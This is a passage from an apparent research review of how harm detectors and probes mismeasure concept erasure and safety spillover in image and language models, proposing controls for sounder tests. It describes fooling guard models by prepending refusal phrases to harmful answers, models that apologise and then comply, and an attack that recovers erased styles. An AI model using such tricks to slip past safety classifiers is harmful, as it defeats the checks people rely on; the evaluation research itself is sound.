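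Suppose g − b, scaled to length 1, has a cosine of 0.5 with v, and a violent picture scores −0.02 along g − b. If training moves the picture's embedding by 0.06 along v, its score rises by 0.03 to 0.01, and Q16 no longer flags it. Softer light or a smiling face might move the embedding that far, even if the picture still contains a knife.

HPSv2 and Q16 use different versions of CLIP, so their embeddings do not share coordinates and the calculation is only an analogy. But models with similar training may make similar mistakes. Kumar and colleagues did not test for this. They used NudeNet, which is not based on CLIP, to confirm that nudity had almost disappeared, but published no similar check for violence or hate.

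Two results suggest that related embeddings do not fully explain the apparent spillover. The version of SafeDiffusion-R1 with only unsafe anchors used the same reward model and detector, yet its rates for harassment and illegal activity did not fall. ESD lowered off-target rates without a CLIP-based reward.

The risk is greater when one classifier both guides the training and scores the result. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, let a fixed classifier guide unlearning. Some starting noises bring back a concept that seemed to be gone. The classifier estimates the probability A that a picture contains the forbidden concept, and the training gives each example a weight of

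A / (average A in the batch).

If two pictures both contain nudity but the classifier scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the first counts nine times as much in training. Training therefore corrects mainly what the classifier detects. Suppose a prompt produces nude pictures from 100 different starting noises, and the classifier detects nudity in 80 of them. Training could remove those 80 and leave the other 20. The same classifier would then detect no nudity, although a person would still see it in 20 pictures.

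### Two detectors on the same prompts

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, checked images for nudity with two detectors, NudeNet and ImageGuard. ImageGuard uses a language model that can also take in images. The table shows the share of images from nudity-related I2P prompts that each detector flagged, and how far that share fell from the original model's.

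| Method | ImageGuard | NudeNet | Fall according to ImageGuard | Fall according to NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.00% | 29.67% | | |
| SPM | 25.00% | 14.00% | 51% | 53% |
| Co-Erasing | 8.33% | 3.67% | 84% | 88% |
| ESD | 8.00% | 3.00% | 84% | 90% |
| AGE | 8.00% | 4.33% | 84% | 85% |
| RECE | 6.33% | 4.67% | 88% | 84% |
| PAIR | 2.67% | 1.33% | 95% | 96% |

The detectors' nudity counts differed, with ImageGuard flagging 72% more of the original model's pictures. But their estimates of how much each method reduced nudity differed by no more than 6 percentage points, so a large reduction is unlikely to be an artifact of one detector.

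Small differences between methods are less reliable. Among Co-Erasing, ESD, AGE and RECE, RECE did best according to ImageGuard and worst according to NudeNet. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 pictures. If that was the test size, NudeNet's results for RECE and ESD differ by only five pictures.

The comparison also helps address the problem of using one detector for both training and testing. The team had used ImageGuard to select the unsafe training pictures for PAIR, their own method, which could have given PAIR an advantage when ImageGuard scored the results. But PAIR also had the lowest rate when scored with NudeNet, which wasn't used in the selection, so any such advantage was probably small.

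Kim and colleagues then showed people pictures from four methods and asked which one best removed the target while keeping everything else. Both people and the language model GPT-5.2 chose PAIR most often, but people chose it 49.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 chose it 74.0% of the time, so the automatic judge overstated how strongly people preferred it.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *VisualErase* that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures as nudity, which makes erasure look less complete than it is. They replaced NudeNet with a judge built on LlavaGuard, a safety model that can read images. This also kept training and testing separate, because they had used NudeNet to locate where to add clothing in the training pictures. They did not keep this separation for celebrities, using the same face recogniser to find the target's face for the training pictures and to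 test whether the erased celebrity still appeared.

NudeNet's results also vary between studies. Gandikota and colleagues found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the same model and prompts, Kumar and colleagues counted 646 body parts, which can come from at most 646 pictures. Different starting noise or detector settings could explain the gap. Methods therefore can't be ranked reliably by comparing counts from different papers.

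All of these comparisons concern nudity, the target concept. None of these teams published a second detector's scores for violence, hate or self-harm, which are the scores that matter most for spillover.

### Broken pictures that pass as safe

A model that can no longer produce recognisable images also produces no nudity. Kumar and colleagues ended up with such a model while comparing rewards for SafeDiffusion-R1. They trained it only on about 1,500 nudity prompts and rewarded it for images that didn't match them. The table compares this negative-only reward with four other cases, using NudeNet for the nudity score. A lower FID and a higher CLIP score are better.

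| Reward | Nudity score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Negative-only | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Matching harmless prompts and avoiding nudity prompts | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, with a penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| The steering reward of SafeDiffusion-R1 | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The negative-only model scored much lower for nudity than the two that matched harmless prompts, but its pictures had also become blurred and lost their structure. NudeNet's result was probably correct, since the pictures likely contained no nudity, but the score would be misleading as evidence that the training had removed only nudity. The steering reward produced an even lower score without this collapse, so a low score does not by itself indicate damage. The loss of image structure could also have lowered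 the negative-only model's rates for violence and hate, but Kumar and colleagues published no category scores for it.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that NudeNet and Q16 often label noise from collapsed models as safe. It replaces their yes-or-no labels with a vision-language model that classifies the harm in each image as fully present, partly present or absent, or marks the image as not relevant to the prompt.

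Counting irrelevant pictures can change the conclusion about spillover. Suppose 42 of 100 pictures generated from violence prompts were violent before an edit. Afterwards, 25 are violent, 35 are safe and 40 are irrelevant to the prompt. A yes-or-no detector shows a fall from 42% to 25%, but 25 of the 60 relevant pictures are violent, which is still about 42%.

However, detectors do not always classify broken pictures as safe. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, EraseDiff had an FID of 307.70, against 37.35 for the original model in the same test. Q16 still flagged 44.9% of EraseDiff's I2P pictures, compared with 48.9% of the original's. If both figures describe the same edited model, severe damage hardly lowered the Q16 rate. The size of this error may therefore depend on what the broken pictures look like, so researchers need to look at them.

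### Refusal phrases and guard models

Detectors for language models have similar problems. The simplest is a rule that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". In the earlier experiment with questions about the model itself, this kind of rule missed many refusals and evasions.

A rule that identifies refusals by listed phrases can create apparent spillover if training changes how a model words its refusals. Suppose a model refuses 100 violent requests both before and after training on cybersecurity, but the number of refusals with a listed phrase falls from 90 to 60. The rule would then count 30 fewer refusals, although the model refuses as often as before.

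Guard models, which are classifiers that label prompts and answers as harmful or harmless, can make the opposite mistake. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of several guard models. One dataset contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on this data could learn to treat any answer with refusal wording as safe, whatever else it contains.

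To test this, the team added a refusal sentence to harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. As a control, they added neutral sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers for which at least one of three sentences added at the start changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Refusal sentences | Neutral sentences |
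|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The single sentence "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" accounted for the whole effect in WildGuard-7B. The model recognised 67% of the harmful answers without this sentence, and possibly as few as 30% with it. The words "fulfill your request" alone changed no verdicts and "I cannot" changed 4.63%, so the effect grew as the sentence became a more complete refusal. The last two models in the table were trained on data with a wider range of safe answers, and refusal sentences affected them barely more than neutral ones did.

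Detector errors matter most after refusal training. A model that learns to apologise in one domain may start apologising in others and then give the harmful answer anyway. A guard model could label many of those answers safe or count them as refusals, which would look like protection spreading to new harms. In about half of the harmful answers, at least one of the refusal sentences made WildGuard-7B change its label from compliance to refusal.

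Researchers can partly correct this error. Feng and colleagues suppressed a small set of internal components in seven guard models, and the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The models still recognized genuine refusals about as well as before. Researchers who can't modify their detector can remove refusal sentences from the answers and score what remains.

### Probes that miss what remains

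Some studies train classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations instead of scoring its outputs. Probe results can also be wrong about whether an edit has removed a concept.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, one for harmfulness and one for prompt length. In the probe's training data, harmful prompts are also longer, so their activations are at (1, 1) and those of harmless prompts are at (−1, −1). The probe may learn to add the two coordinates and label a positive total as harmful. If an edit then sets the harmfulness coordinate to 0, the activations move to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the probe still labels every prompt correctly. It is now detecting only length, though its accuracy seems to show that the concept survived.

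The opposite error is also possible. If an edit subtracts 3 from the first coordinate of every activation, the two groups move to (−2, 1) and (−4, −1). The old probe now labels everything harmless, so the edit appears to have removed the concept. But the groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe could separate them perfectly.

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, state the condition for removal more precisely. They adjust an image model's text encoder until a classifier can no longer distinguish its embeddings of prompts with the concept from its embeddings of safe ones. They also prove that

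R_concept ≤ R_safe + d/2,

where R is the probability that a prompt of each kind produces a picture with the concept. The quantity d is twice the largest difference that any classifier in a broad class can find between the two groups of embeddings. For example, if the best classifier labels 60% of the first group and 10% of the second as containing the concept, d is 1. The bound then allows the concept to appear in up to 50% of pictures from concept prompts, even if it never appears for safe ones.

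The guarantee depends on the best possible classifier. A failed probe is weak evidence of removal because another probe may still tell the groups apart. Probe studies should train new probes after the edit and test them on prompts matched for length, topic and style.

### Where detector error is not the explanation

Some evidence of off-target effects does not depend on a harm detector. Erasing a concept from an image model made it worse at drawing related animals and objects, and human raters noticed the loss of quality. Language models trained to unlearn a concept gave wrong answers to factual questions, and a program can mark those answers without judging harm. These findings establish that suppressing one concept can affect others, but not that suppressing nudity reduces violence.

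The violence and hate scores for image models trained to suppress nudity all came from some version of Q16, sometimes combined with NudeNet, but detector error does not easily explain the differences between methods. The same detector scored images from DuMo and MACE, yet MACE lowered the average rate for non-sexual categories far more. A fixed error would affect both methods, so their images must have differed in some way, though possibly in quality rather than violence.

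Detector errors can also hide real spillover. In the earlier example with a false positive rate of 14%, measured rates of 43% and 37% correspond to true rates of about 34% and 27%. The true rate falls by about 21%, but the measured rate falls by only 14%. Schramowski and colleagues noticed that Q16 still flags pictures in which the inappropriate content is much reduced, so if an edit turns a severe injury into a small bloodstain, the yes-or-no score may not change.

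A general detector can also miss changes that cancel out. If an edit removes violence from ten pictures and makes ten others disgusting, the overall share of pictures that Q16 flags stays the same. An unchanged share therefore does not show that off-target harms were unaffected.

Even a correct score may not measure what a model can still draw. Xiang and colleagues tested a model from which ESD had erased Van Gogh's style. The style appeared for only 2% of ordinary prompts, but an attack that bypassed the text recovered it in 60% of cases. Likewise, after a real fall in violence on I2P, the model may still be able to produce violent pictures that the prompts no longer trigger.

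### Controls for a sound test

Human labels are the best check, provided that raters judge each harm separately and do not know which model produced each picture. A small study could test the largest claims of spillover. If human ratings matched the published Q16 rates, about 40 pictures from each model would usually be enough to detect a fall as large as SafeDiffusion-R1's, from 46% to 17% for violence. Detecting a fall from 43% to 37%, as with ESD, would take about 1,000 pictures from each.

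An automatic detector can then label the remaining pictures, but it should come from a different model family than the reward model and should not be used to choose the training data. A vision-language judge may not be independent, because many use a CLIP-style encoder to read images. Researchers should compare the detector with the human labels both before and after the edit, since a change in its error rate creates false spillover.

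Researchers could test whether the effect is specific to harm by using the same method to erase a harmless concept, as a placebo, and then measuring violence again. If erasing nudity lowered the violence rate from 46% to 30%, and erasing umbrellas lowered it to 38%, only 8 of the 16 points could be specific to nudity. The placebo should be something that often appears with people, in case the method damages faces and bodies.

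The two edits also need to do the same amount of general damage. Suppressing umbrellas and suppressing nudity at the same strength setting may have different effects, so researchers should adjust the setting until both edited models draw clothed people and follow ordinary prompts equally well. They should also separately count pictures that no longer match their prompts.

Each prompt should be run with several starting noises, and every model should use the same ones. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, some prompts produced no forbidden content with the benchmark's fixed noise, but the concept returned in up to 55% of pictures when only the noise changed. With one picture per prompt, the effect of a few lucky starting noises could be mistaken for a change in the model.

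For language models, the control is a model trained for just as long on a harmless subject, with refusals of similar length and wording. Human raters should judge separately whether an answer would help someone cause harm and whether it contains a refusal. This would identify answers that apologise and then comply, and answers that are safe only because they make no sense.
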